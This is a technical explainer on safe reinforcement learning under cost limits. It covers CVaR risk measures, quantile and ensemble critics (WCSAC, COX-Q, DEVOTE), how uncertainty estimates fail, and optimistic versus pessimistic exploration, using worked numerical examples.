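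The discount factor also determines how much weight the cost critic gives to future costs. A cost incurred 100 steps ahead is discounted to 37% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$, but to only 8% at $\gamma = 0.975$.

The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly, and it describes only the start of an episode, whereas off-policy methods apply the limit to states from throughout the replay buffer. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, justify this by treating every visited state as a possible starting state. They consider this valid when discounting is strong or episodes are long, and report that it works well in practice even when neither condition holds.

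If cost marks serious accidents, the cost limit determines how often they may happen. In their driving tests, Li and colleagues assigned a cost of 10 to a collision or similar error and set the limit at 0.01 per episode, which allows one such event in a thousand drives.

### What an average hides

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal near a hazard, with a cost limit of 15 per episode. Soft Actor-Critic with a Lagrange multiplier met the limit, with an average cost of 14.3, but the worst 10% of its test episodes averaged 141.8. Those episodes account for nearly all of the 14.3, so the other 90% had almost no cost.

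A policy can also meet the cost limit on average but often exceed it by a small amount. In a two-step example from the same paper, each move gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. A policy that moves 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8 but exceeds the limit in 81% of episodes.

CVaR looks at the bad outcomes directly. For a random cost $Z$ and a tail share $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \ge F_Z^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right]$$

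where $F_Z^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ is the cost that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. Say eight test episodes cost 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 14 and 30. Their mean is 7.5, comfortably under a limit of 10. CVaR at 0.5 is the mean of the worst four, 13.75, and CVaR at 0.25 is the mean of the worst two, 22. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average.

Papers use $\alpha$ in opposite senses. In both WCSAC papers, $\alpha$ is the size of the tail, so a smaller $\alpha$ is more cautious. In *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024), $\alpha$ is the share left out of the average, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain average and $\alpha = 0.75$ gives the average of the worst 25%. McCarthy and colleagues use both senses in one paper. They define CVaR over the worst $\alpha$, but their formula for computing it averages the quantiles from $\alpha$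 to 1.

The two conventions give the same result at 0.5, so a trial run at that level can't show whether the wrong one is in use. At 0.25, the wrong convention averages the worst three quarters of episodes instead of the worst quarter. For the eight episodes above, the result is 10 instead of 22, so a policy far over the limit appears to meet it exactly.

Bounding CVaR is also stricter than satisfying the limit in a given share of episodes. McCarthy and colleagues describe a level of 0.05 as training the agent to satisfy the limit in 95% of episodes. A bound on CVaR at that level does imply this, but an agent can satisfy the limit in 95% of episodes and still violate the bound. If 96 episodes out of 100 have zero cost and four have a cost of 100, the agent stays under a limit of 10 in 96% of them, but its CVaR at 0.05 is 80. The bound still allows some violations. If the worst quarter of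 episodes consists of one with a cost of 4 and another with a cost of 16, CVaR at 0.25 is 10, which meets the limit.

The choice of cost limit depends on whether the severity of a violation matters or only whether one occurs. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that simple changes to the penalty function let Lagrangian methods bound either the probability of a violation or its expected severity.

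A practitioner must also decide whether the tail consists of episodes or of single steps. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) puts the CVaR limit on a quantity measured at each step, such as the robot's speed. This suits a speed limit better than a limit on accumulated harm, because the CVaR is the same whether a hundred hazard steps are spread over many episodes or all fall in one. The WCSAC family works with accumulated cost instead.

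### Learning the distribution of cost

An ordinary cost critic outputs only the mean cost, which isn't enough to compute CVaR. A *quantile critic* outputs several quantiles of the cost distribution. The 0.75 quantile, for example, is the value that 75% of outcomes fall below.

The method for learning these points, *quantile regression*, penalizes errors unequally. Let $\delta$ be the observed cost minus the estimate. For quantile level $\tau$ the loss is

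$$\rho_\tau(\delta) = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}\right|\,|\delta|$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\delta<0\}$ is 1 if the estimate was too high and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.75$, each unit of underestimation costs 0.75 and each unit of overestimation 0.25. Place the estimate at 10 among the eight episode costs. Two outcomes lie above it and pull it up with a combined force of $2 \times 0.75 = 1.5$, while six lie below and pull it down with $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. The forces balance, so the estimate stays between 6 and 14, where the 0.75 quantile belongs.

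As with an ordinary critic, the agent uses a single stored step to build its targets, but it now builds one for each quantile predicted for the next state and action. Each target is the step's cost plus $\gamma$ times that quantile. If the step cost 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the next quantiles are 0, 2 and 6, the targets are 1, 2.98 and 6.94. The critic compares each of its current quantiles with every target.

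The plain quantile loss has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from one constant to another. Implementations therefore replace $|\delta|$ with $\mathcal{L}_\kappa(\delta)/\kappa$, where $\mathcal{L}_\kappa$ is the *Huber loss*, quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_\kappa(\delta)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta|\le\kappa\\[2pt] \kappa\left(|\delta|-\tfrac12\kappa\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

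The quantile Huber loss makes training easier, but Yang and colleagues warn that it can bias the learned distribution. This bias can be dangerous because it can make the estimated cost too low. Suppose an action has a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the 0.95 quantile of its cost is 1. With $\kappa = 1$, every error falls in the quadratic zone, and the loss is smallest at an estimate of about 0.68. Yang and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$ with discounted cost limits between 0.8 and 2.5, where an error of that size matters. They left the extent of the bias in practice to future research.

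CVaR is the average of the critic's upper quantiles. In its navigation tasks, COX-Q uses 32 evenly spaced quantiles and averages the top 16, which gives CVaR at 0.5. The formula that Li and colleagues print divides the sum by the total number of quantiles, which would halve the result, so an implementation should divide by the number of quantiles summed. An *implicit quantile network* instead takes the level $\tau$ as an input, so the agent can draw random levels from the top share $\alpha$ and average the resulting quantile values.

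### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) adds a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to Soft Actor-Critic and replaces the expected cost with CVaR in both the actor's objective and the update of $\lambda$. It still explores by sampling actions randomly around the policy's mean. ORAC adds optimistic exploration to WCSAC, and COX-Q can also use WCSAC's updates.

The 2021 version assumes that the accumulated cost follows a Gaussian distribution. One network learns the mean $Q_c$ and another learns the variance $V_c$, which obeys its own Bellman equation:

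$$V_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')\right)^2 + \gamma^2 V_c(s',a')\right] - Q_c(s,a)^2$$

CVaR then has a closed form,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q_c + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_c}$$

with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor in front of the standard deviation is 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.27 at 0.25 and 1.75 at 0.1.

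Yang and colleagues tested this version on the goal-and-hazard task with the limit of 15, using three training runs per method and 300 test episodes:

| Method | Average cost | CVaR at 0.1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic with multiplier | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

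Only the strictest setting kept the worst 10% under the limit. The steep drop between the top two rows is somewhat suspect, because bounding the worst 90% is nearly the same as bounding the average. With three runs per method, one bad run could account for most of the drop.

The Gaussian assumption fails when a few outcomes are much worse than the rest. The eight episode costs have a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of about 9.5, so the formula gives a CVaR of 19.6 at $\alpha = 0.25$, but the true value is 22. The underestimate is larger further into the tail. For the single worst episode ($\alpha = 0.125$), the formula gives 23.1 instead of 30.

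In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the Gaussian critic with an implicit quantile network. They compared the two in a toy game in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. When every spy served 100 missions, costs were roughly Gaussian and both versions kept CVaR within the limit. Retiring unproductive spies after five missions split the costs into two clusters. The quantile version still met the limit at every risk level, but the Gaussian version met it only for $\alpha$ of about 0.7 or more.

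The gap was wide on harder navigation tasks. With a limit of 25 on CVaR at 0.5, the Gaussian version reached 38.3 on PointGoal and 63.0 on CarButton, while the quantile version reached 22.6 and 20.1. The shape of the tail can't fully explain this gap, because the Gaussian version also exceeded the limit at $\alpha = 1$, where its formula reduces to the mean. Its average cost on PointGoal was then 40.4. In those runs $\lambda$ settled at a small value, apparently because the critic estimated an unsafe policy's cost to be within the limit. So the quantile network probably also helped by learning the mean better.

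### A linear form of the same risk

McCarthy and colleagues found that even the quantile version could fail to meet its limit, and they switched to a different way of computing CVaR on most tasks. It comes from Kim and colleagues and rests on a second formula for the same quantity. With $\alpha$ as the tail share,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\beta}\left\{\beta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\beta)_+\right]\right\}$$

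where $(Z-\beta)_+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $\beta$, or zero if it does not. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in confidence bounds.) For the eight episodes with $\alpha = 0.25$, a threshold of 2 gives 26 and a threshold of 20 gives 25. Any threshold from 6 to 14 gives 22, which is the CVaR.

For a fixed $\beta$, the expression is an ordinary expectation, linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, so it is much easier to optimize. Kim and colleagues split the problem into two levels. The inner level finds the best policy for a given $\beta$, and the outer level looks for the $\beta$ whose policy earns the most reward within the limit. Following the gradient could trap the outer search in a poor solution, so they maintain a probability distribution over $\beta$ and shift it toward the values that perform best. A poorly chosen $\beta$ can only make the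 risk look larger, so it errs on the safe side.

This procedure provably converges to the best policy, whereas earlier methods for CVaR limits guaranteed only a local optimum. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions and does not extend to neural networks.

The single threshold also fixes a problem in WCSAC, which computes CVaR separately for each stored state and adjusts $\lambda$ by the average. Suppose half of all episodes start in an empty room and have cost 0, and half start in a crowded room and have cost 16. Neither room involves any randomness, so the two CVaRs are 0 and 16, and their average of 8 satisfies a limit of 10. But the worst half of episodes has cost 16, which is the value the linear form gives with one $\beta$ for both rooms.

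Limiting risk over a whole episode also requires tracking past cost, because a robot that has used most of its allowance should act differently from one that has used none. Kim and colleagues add the cost so far to the state. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) does the same with accumulated reward. The formula in ORAC's appendix counts only cost from the current step onward.

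That appendix compares the two ways of estimating CVaR inside WCSAC, with a limit of 10 on CVaR at 0.5 and five training runs each:

| Task and estimate | Reward | Average cost | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, sampled quantiles | 34.9 | 8.0 | 14.3 ± 4.2 |
| PointGoal1, linear form | 33.9 | 5.1 | 9.0 ± 1.6 |
| PointButton1, sampled quantiles | 16.2 | 14.8 | 25.8 ± 5.7 |
| PointButton1, linear form | 14.6 | 7.2 | 13.0 ± 4.4 |

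The linear form met the limit on PointGoal1 with a small loss of reward. On PointButton1, which has moving obstacles, it halved the tail cost but missed the limit. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of optimizing a nonlinear measure, though they did not test that explanation separately. In their maze, however, the linear form failed to find the solution under any conditions they tried, so they kept the sampled quantiles there.

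### The price of caution

CVaR can only stay the same or grow as the tail share shrinks, so a limit at 0.25 admits no new policies and rules out many that would meet it at 0.5. The best remaining policy therefore tends to earn less reward. In McCarthy and colleagues' main experiments, moving WCSAC from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered its reward from 33.8 to 32.1 on PointGoal1 and from 14.2 to 10.1 on PointButton1. The drop was larger for the 2022 quantile version on its PointGoal task, where reward was 15.5 with a limit on the average cost and 9.2 with the same limit on CVaR at 0.5.

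Some of the loss comes from learning too little. Suppose going through a gap between two hazards always has a discounted cost of 1.5, and the limit is 2.46. The robot has hardly tried it, and the critic's eight quantiles for that cost are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.6. Their mean is 1.5, the true cost, so a learner that limits the average would go through the gap. With a limit on CVaR at 0.25, the learner averages the top two quantiles, gets 3.6, which is over the limit, and avoids the gap.

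The critic represents a lack of data about the gap in the same way as real randomness, and without visits the eight quantiles never converge to 1.5. McCarthy and colleagues suspect that this kind of overestimate is why WCSAC sometimes gets stuck in their maze and never takes the safe route.

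## Estimating what the critics do not know

When one critic gives a wide spread of cost estimates, as it does for the gap, we can't tell whether the spread reflects chance or missing data. Comparing several critics helps, because they tend to agree only where they have data.

An optimistic agent chooses well only if this comparison is accurate. If the uncertainty at an untried action is too low, the action's upper bound is barely above its mean, and the agent passes it over. If the uncertainty stays high somewhere the agent already knows well, the agent keeps returning there needlessly.

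### Disagreement between critics

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that estimate the same quantity. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) describes the standard form, in which the networks share a design and training data and differ only in their random initial weights. Training brings their outputs close together on the data, but elsewhere each network's output still depends partly on its initial weights.

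For very wide networks trained on ordinary regression, theory gives the size of the disagreement. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, start from this formula for the variance across an infinitely large ensemble:

$$\mathbb{V}(x) = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)$$

Here $X$ stands for the training inputs, and $\Theta(x,x')$ is a similarity that measures how much a training step at $x'$ changes the output at $x$. Suppose there is one training input and every input has similarity 1 to itself. The formula then reduces to 1 minus the squared similarity. An input with similarity 0.9 to the data has a variance of 0.19, and one with similarity 0.2 has a variance of 0.96. The observed outcomes do not appear in the formula, so in this setting disagreement depends only on where the data lie. (Critics fit the theory less well,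 because their training targets contain their own predictions.)

OAC measures the disagreement between two critics as half the gap between their estimates. For larger ensembles, most methods use the standard deviation. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average gap over all pairs of critics, which is less sensitive to a single stray estimate. Averaging the 45 gaps among ten critics takes very little computation compared with running the ten networks.

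### Separating the two uncertainties

An ensemble of quantile critics can separate lack of data from randomness. Suppose the robot has three cost critics with four quantiles each. It has often used a crossing where a moving obstacle sometimes hits it, but has hardly tried the gap. The average estimated cost is 1.5 for each.

| Quantile level | Crossing: critics 1, 2, 3 | Mean | Spread | Gap: critics 1, 2, 3 | Mean | Spread |
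|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.7, 1.2, 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.375 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.8, 1.4, 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.625 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 0.875 | 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | 5.2 | 0.08 | 1.0, 1.8, 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.65 |

The "spread" columns give the standard deviation across critics at one quantile level, which is the epistemic uncertainty. The change in the mean from the top row to the bottom reflects the aleatoric uncertainty. At the crossing, the critics all predict nearly the same thing, a cost that is usually small and occasionally above 5, so the robot would learn little from further visits. In the gap, each critic predicts a fairly steady cost, but the predicted level varies from critic to critic.

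Li and colleagues use this calculation in COX-Q. At each quantile level $m$, they take the mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ across critics and compute a bound, either $\mu_m + \beta\sigma_m$ or $\mu_m - \beta\sigma_m$. They then average the bounds over levels. With $\beta = 1$, the CVaR at 0.5 lies between 2.77 and 2.93 for the crossing and between 1.09 and 2.31 for the gap. Working level by level preserves the critics' greater disagreement about bad outcomes in the gap, where the spread is 0.65 at the top level but only 0.53 between the three critics' averages.

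The separation isn't perfect. If all three critics gave the gap the same quantiles, ranging from 0.2 to 4.6, their disagreement would be zero and the calculation would attribute the whole spread to chance, so an optimistic agent would have no reason to investigate the gap.

### Noise mistaken for ignorance

Critics can also make the opposite error and keep disagreeing about a place the agent already knows well, because returns from a noisy area take many visits to average out. *OVD-Explorer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines the estimates for one position in a simulated room with uneven noise. Moving left had both the highest noise and higher epistemic uncertainty, so an agent that followed epistemic uncertainty alone would have headed into the noise.

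OVD-Explorer gives each action two reward distributions with the same noise $\sigma_a$. Their means are the upper and lower confidence bounds, $\mu + \beta\sigma_e$ and $\mu - \beta\sigma_e$, where $\sigma_e$ is the epistemic uncertainty. It scores an action by the probability that a draw from the pessimistic distribution falls below the optimistic value. If both distributions are Gaussian and the optimistic value is the upper mean, the score is

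$$\Phi\left(\frac{2\beta\sigma_e}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, an action with noise 2 scores 0.84 and an action with noise 4 scores 0.69. The score is higher when epistemic uncertainty is large relative to noise. As data accumulate, $\sigma_e$ shrinks while the noise remains, and the preference for noisy areas fades.

Liu and colleagues use this score to derive an exploration rule that moves the policy's mean along the gradient of the optimistic value. Noise at the current action mainly affects the length of the step, so the method probably shortens steps in noisy regions more than it steers around those regions.

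In the noisy room, the agent earned 100 for reaching a corner and nothing otherwise. Over five runs, OVD-Explorer averaged 59.3, while versions of OAC and Soft Actor-Critic with quantile critics averaged 3.0 and 0, respectively. When the noise was greater on the goal's side of the room, OVD-Explorer only tied with OAC in two of four settings.

On five MuJoCo tasks with added noise, Liu and colleagues report an average of 422.8 for the better version of OVD-Explorer and 270.3 for OAC. One pendulum task accounts for 72% of that difference. Soft Actor-Critic with quantile critics, which doesn't explore optimistically, averaged 408.3, so OVD-Explorer's noise-aware optimism improved on it by less than 4%. Most of OVD-Explorer's advantage over OAC on these tasks came from avoiding the harm that ordinary optimism did.

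### Critics that agree too easily

Critics can also agree because they are trained on the same target. Suppose two critics value the next state at 10 and 20, the reward is 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If each critic uses its own estimate to compute its target, they move toward 9.9 and 19.8, and their disagreement about the next state carries back to the current one. If both use the minimum, as in Soft Actor-Critic, they both move toward 9.9 and come to agree about the current state, although neither has learned anything about the next one.

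Ghasemipour and colleagues found that when networks share a lower confidence bound as their target, the resulting bound can be higher than the mean. With a shared target, the algorithm computes the standard deviation before propagating it back through earlier states, whereas with separate targets it propagates each network's error first. The weights used to propagate the standard deviation can be negative, because training a network at one state can lower its output at another. For example, standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.0 with weights of 1 and −0.5 give a total of −0.3, and subtracting this from the mean raises the bound above it. This happened for at least one state in 221 of 1,000 simulated problems.

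They also tested the two kinds of target in *offline* learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. On the large mazes for a simulated ant, 64 networks with separate targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, while the best earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. Shared targets failed completely on the ant mazes with either 4 or 64 networks, although their code differed from the code for separate targets by only two lines. But on simpler locomotion tasks with four networks, a shared minimum did as well as separate targets. These scores measure the finished policy, so they are indirect evidence of how good the uncertainty estimate is.

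COX-Q pools the quantiles of all its critics, sorts them and trains every critic on the result. This makes cost learning more stable, but it also gives the critics highly correlated gradients. Li and colleagues name this as the major limitation of their study because it may suppress disagreement about unfamiliar actions. The upper and lower bounds would then both lie close to the mean. A larger $\beta$ would widen the bounds everywhere, but it could not restore a lost difference between familiar and unfamiliar actions.

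### The study behind DEVOTE

DEVOTE (September 2026) is based on a systematic study of how uncertainty estimates fail. Diaz-Bone and colleagues examined how networks represent uncertainty, how they propagate it from later states to earlier ones, and how the exploring actor optimizes it. The study covers reward and exploration without a cost limit, and DEVOTE has no cost critic.

The failure in representation is that uncertainty can vanish between clusters of data. A common way to keep ensemble members apart is a *randomized prior*, a fixed random function $g$ added to each member's output. The trainable part learns to cancel $g$ where there are data, and the members disagree elsewhere to the extent that $g$ is not cancelled. The usual choice for $g$ is a random ReLU network, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such networks are nearly straight lines over the range they tested. A correction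 that cancels a straight line at two clusters also cancels it everywhere between them, so the members' outputs agree there even though none of the members has data in that region.

Their remedy is a prior made of many random waves:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i)$$

They draw the frequencies $\omega_i$ so that the correlation between two inputs at distance $D$ is $\exp(-D^2/2\ell^2)$. With a *length scale* $\ell$ of 1, the correlation is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. Cancelling the waves at the data therefore leaves them mostly unchanged a few length scales away.

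They tested this on eight standard regression datasets, leaving out the middle third of the data along one input dimension, and used two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that an unfamiliar point gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. For this measure, they counted only unfamiliar points that the network predicted badly. The second is the correlation between the uncertainty and the size of the error.

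| Method (ten members) | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, synthetic task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Random ReLU priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Wave priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Wave priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

Wave priors were best for detecting unfamiliar points, but on the eight datasets the plain ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with the errors. The "true" values there came from another network trained on all the data, so the correlations are approximate. On the synthetic task, ReLU priors had an AUROC of 0.995 even though their uncertainty collapsed between clusters. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can be nearly perfect when every estimate is far too small.

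The failure in propagation appears when a critic with a randomized prior learns from the Bellman equation. The trainable part then has to fit

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

instead of the reward alone. With $r = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $g = 0.8$ at the current step and $g = -0.5$ at the next, the network sees an effective reward of about −1.2. The random function has leaked into the reward as noise.

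DEVOTE prevents this by training separate networks. One learns the value of the reward. Another, the corrector $c$, learns to cancel $g$, and the leftover $|g+c|$ measures how unfamiliar a state and action are. A third learns the discounted sum of the leftovers the exploring actor can reach later. If everything nearby is familiar but the leftover two steps ahead is 0.4, the bonus at the current step is $0.99^2 \times 0.4 \approx 0.39$. The absolute values keep positive and negative leftovers from canceling in the sum.

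To test propagation, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a half-trained policy and compared the critics' predictions with returns from actual runs. On a cart-pole swing-up task, separating the networks improved both the ranking of unfamiliar states and the correlation with error at every length scale they tried. On a running robot, separating them improved both measures only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Predictions remained poor in parts of the rarely visited regions with either method.

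The failure in optimization is that the exploring actor stops adapting. Every visit reduces the bonus there, so the actor's objective keeps moving, and a network trained for long on a changing objective can lose its ability to learn. DEVOTE periodically moves the weights of the exploring actor and of the network that predicts future leftovers partway toward new random values:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\lambda_{\text{reset}})\,\theta + \lambda_{\text{reset}}\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

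In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent with $\lambda_{\text{reset}} = 0.5$ had moved into the other arm after 500,000 steps, while an agent without resets was still in the part it had already explored. Across five runs per setting, stronger resets generally increased the share of the maze the agent visited. Resets also reduced the number of inactive neurons, but some agents still explored too little after that number had fallen close to zero, so inactive neurons don't fully explain the poor exploration.

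Diaz-Bone and colleagues then tested the complete method on three exploration tasks without rewards. DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and more of the running robot's possible velocities than the four comparison methods, and matched the best of them on a grid task. Removing parts of the method showed that resets mattered most in the maze, while the wave prior and the separate networks mattered more for the robot. The best length scale was 1 in the maze and 7.5 for the robot, and they chose it for each task after trial runs of exploration. A robot learning under a cost limit would incur cost during such runs.

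### Alternatives and their running costs

Using separate networks slows training. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that 4 separate networks trained at 0.64 times the speed of a single network, and 64 trained at 0.11 times. An ensemble that shared everything except the last layer ran at 0.92 times with 4 members and 0.88 times with 64, but it failed on the ant mazes under most settings.

Randomized priors add a pass through a fixed network for each ensemble member, but these networks need no training. In the DEVOTE comparison, an agent with ReLU priors that followed one ensemble member per episode explored the spiral maze well but gained little elsewhere. *Diverse projection ensembles* are designed to make their members differ. Li and colleagues suggest either method as a future remedy for COX-Q. Both use ensembles, so the computation grows with the number of critics.

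Contextual similarity distillation needs only one extra model, which estimates the variance of an ensemble without training the ensemble. If we label each training input with its similarity to the query $x$ and fit a network to those labels, the network's prediction at $x$ equals the second term in the variance formula. With one training input at similarity 0.9, the prediction is 0.81 and the variance is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$, as before. Fitting a new network for every query would be far too slow, so the method trains one network that takes the query as a second input.

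On image datasets, Zanger and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.966 for this method, 0.940 for 15 separate networks and 0.923 for three. They also used the estimate as an exploration bonus in three versions of a first-person maze game with no reward before the goal. Only their method reached the goal in every run of all three, ahead of an ensemble with randomized priors. The underlying theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks, a fixed dataset and queries known in advance. A replay buffer keeps changing, and Zanger and colleagues call the effect on training an open problem.

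An ordinary critic estimates the value of one policy, so disagreement among critics that share a target policy reflects uncertainty about that policy only. If the critics have separate target policies, their disagreement is hard to interpret because they estimate the values of different policies. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the critic the policy as an input, represented by the policy's actions and internal activations on a small set of learned test states. In an ensemble of these critics, each member is a guess about the values of all policies, and each actor update improves a policy against one randomly chosen member.

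This method matched or beat the strongest competitor on all eight of its simulated dog and humanoid tasks. Like the stronger competitors, it used ten critics and ten critic updates per actor update, but it also reused every transition for several actors, so its critics did more computation. Bai and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the policy input, so the scores don't show that the uncertainty estimate was better.

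### Checks before trusting an estimate

The first check is whether the uncertainty estimate ranks unfamiliar states above familiar ones. Diaz-Bone and colleagues estimated how often the policy visits each test state, called the most visited third familiar and the least visited third unfamiliar, and computed the uncertainty estimate's AUROC for telling the two groups apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means optimism will send the agent to more or less arbitrary places.

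The uncertainty estimate should also be larger where the critic's error is larger. Checking this requires returns to compare with the critic's predictions. For each test state, Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran the frozen policy 16 times, averaged the discounted returns, and correlated the difference between this average and the critic's prediction with the critic's uncertainty. Comparing the sizes of the errors and uncertainties is also useful, since a good correlation does not rule out uncertainties that are ten times too small.

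Both checks then need repeating for the cost critics, which are more likely to fail them because cost is often sparse. Suppose the robot has passed a blind corner 20 times without a collision, and the true collision rate is 5% per pass. At that rate, 20 passes in a row without a collision happen 36% of the time. All 20 stored costs are 0, so every critic predicts about 0 and they agree. Training each critic on a different random sample of the data doesn't help, because every sample contains only zeros. In the idealized formula above, the variance at an input falls to zero after a single visit, so it can't reflect how few passes there have been.

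In COX-Q's navigation tests, the critics underestimated cost early in training, and the robot exceeded its cost limit. Li and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs and consider it a bigger obstacle on those tasks than the exploration method. They measured the error in the cost estimates, but not whether the critics disagreed more where that error was larger.

Sixteen runs per state are also too few for rare costs. If 1% of runs end in a collision, 16 runs contain no collision 85% of the time, and a critic that predicts zero cost then appears to be exactly right. About 1,600 runs would include about 16 collisions, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a quarter of its value. These runs should be done in a simulator to avoid real collisions on a physical robot.

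## Whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about cost

Suppose three cost critics estimate the cost of an action at 3, 4 and 8, and the limit is 5. The estimates have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.16. With $\beta_c = 1$, the lower confidence bound is 2.84 and the upper bound is 7.16. An agent that uses the lower bound treats the action as safe, while one that uses the upper bound treats it as unsafe. Because the mean equals the limit, any positive $\beta_c$ would make them disagree.

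As with the narrow gap between two hazards, the optimistic agent would try the action and learn its true cost, but might do harm in the process. The pessimistic agent would avoid that risk by not trying the action, so it would never find out whether the action was safe.

Pessimism doesn't always rule out exploration, because the limit applies to an average. Suppose the agent also knows an action that costs 2. If it picks the doubtful action with probability $p$ and the known one otherwise, its pessimistic expected cost is $2 + 5.16p$, which stays within the limit for $p$ up to 0.58. If the known action costs 4.9, the agent can pick the doubtful one only about 4% of the time, and if the known action costs 5, it can't pick the doubtful one at all. How fast a pessimistic agent can explore therefore depends on the gap between the limit and the cost of an action it already knows to be safe.

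### Counting lost reward and excess cost

Most of the proofs concern *tabular* problems, in which the agent can keep a separate count for each of $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at the start, and it learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Let $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ be the expected reward and cost of one episode under policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that respects the limit $d$. If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its *regret* and its *violation* are

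$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k)\right], \qquad \text{Violation}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\; V_c(\pi_k) - d\right)$$

If the regret over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{K}$, the total keeps growing but the average per episode shrinks toward zero. Going from 100 episodes to 10,000 multiplies the total by 10 and divides the average by 10.

Violation compares the limit with the expected cost of each policy, so individual episodes can exceed the limit even when the violation is zero.

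### Optimism about both reward and cost

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyzes agents that are optimistic about everything. Its OptCMDP algorithm estimates costs and transition probabilities from the data it has collected, with confidence intervals that narrow roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. Before each episode, it computes the best policy using the low end of every cost interval and the most favorable plausible transition probabilities.

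Optimism about cost keeps the agent from ruling out the best policy by mistake. Suppose the best policy has a true cost of 4.8, the limit is 5, and the agent's current estimate is 5.3 with an uncertainty of 0.7. The optimistic cost is 4.6, so the policy remains available. The pessimistic cost is 6.0, which would exclude it. As long as the intervals contain the true values, the optimistic cost of any policy is at most its true cost, so every policy that meets the limit also appears to meet it. OptCMDP therefore requires that a safe policy exists, but the agent doesn't need to know one at the start.

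By the same reasoning, any policy the agent runs can exceed the cost limit only by about the width of the interval, because its optimistic cost is within the limit. If that width is $1/\sqrt{k}$ in episode $k$, the total excess over 10,000 episodes is at most about 200. The full proof requires counting visits to each state and action separately, but it gives the same rate. With high probability, regret and violation over $K$ episodes both grow no faster than $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms.

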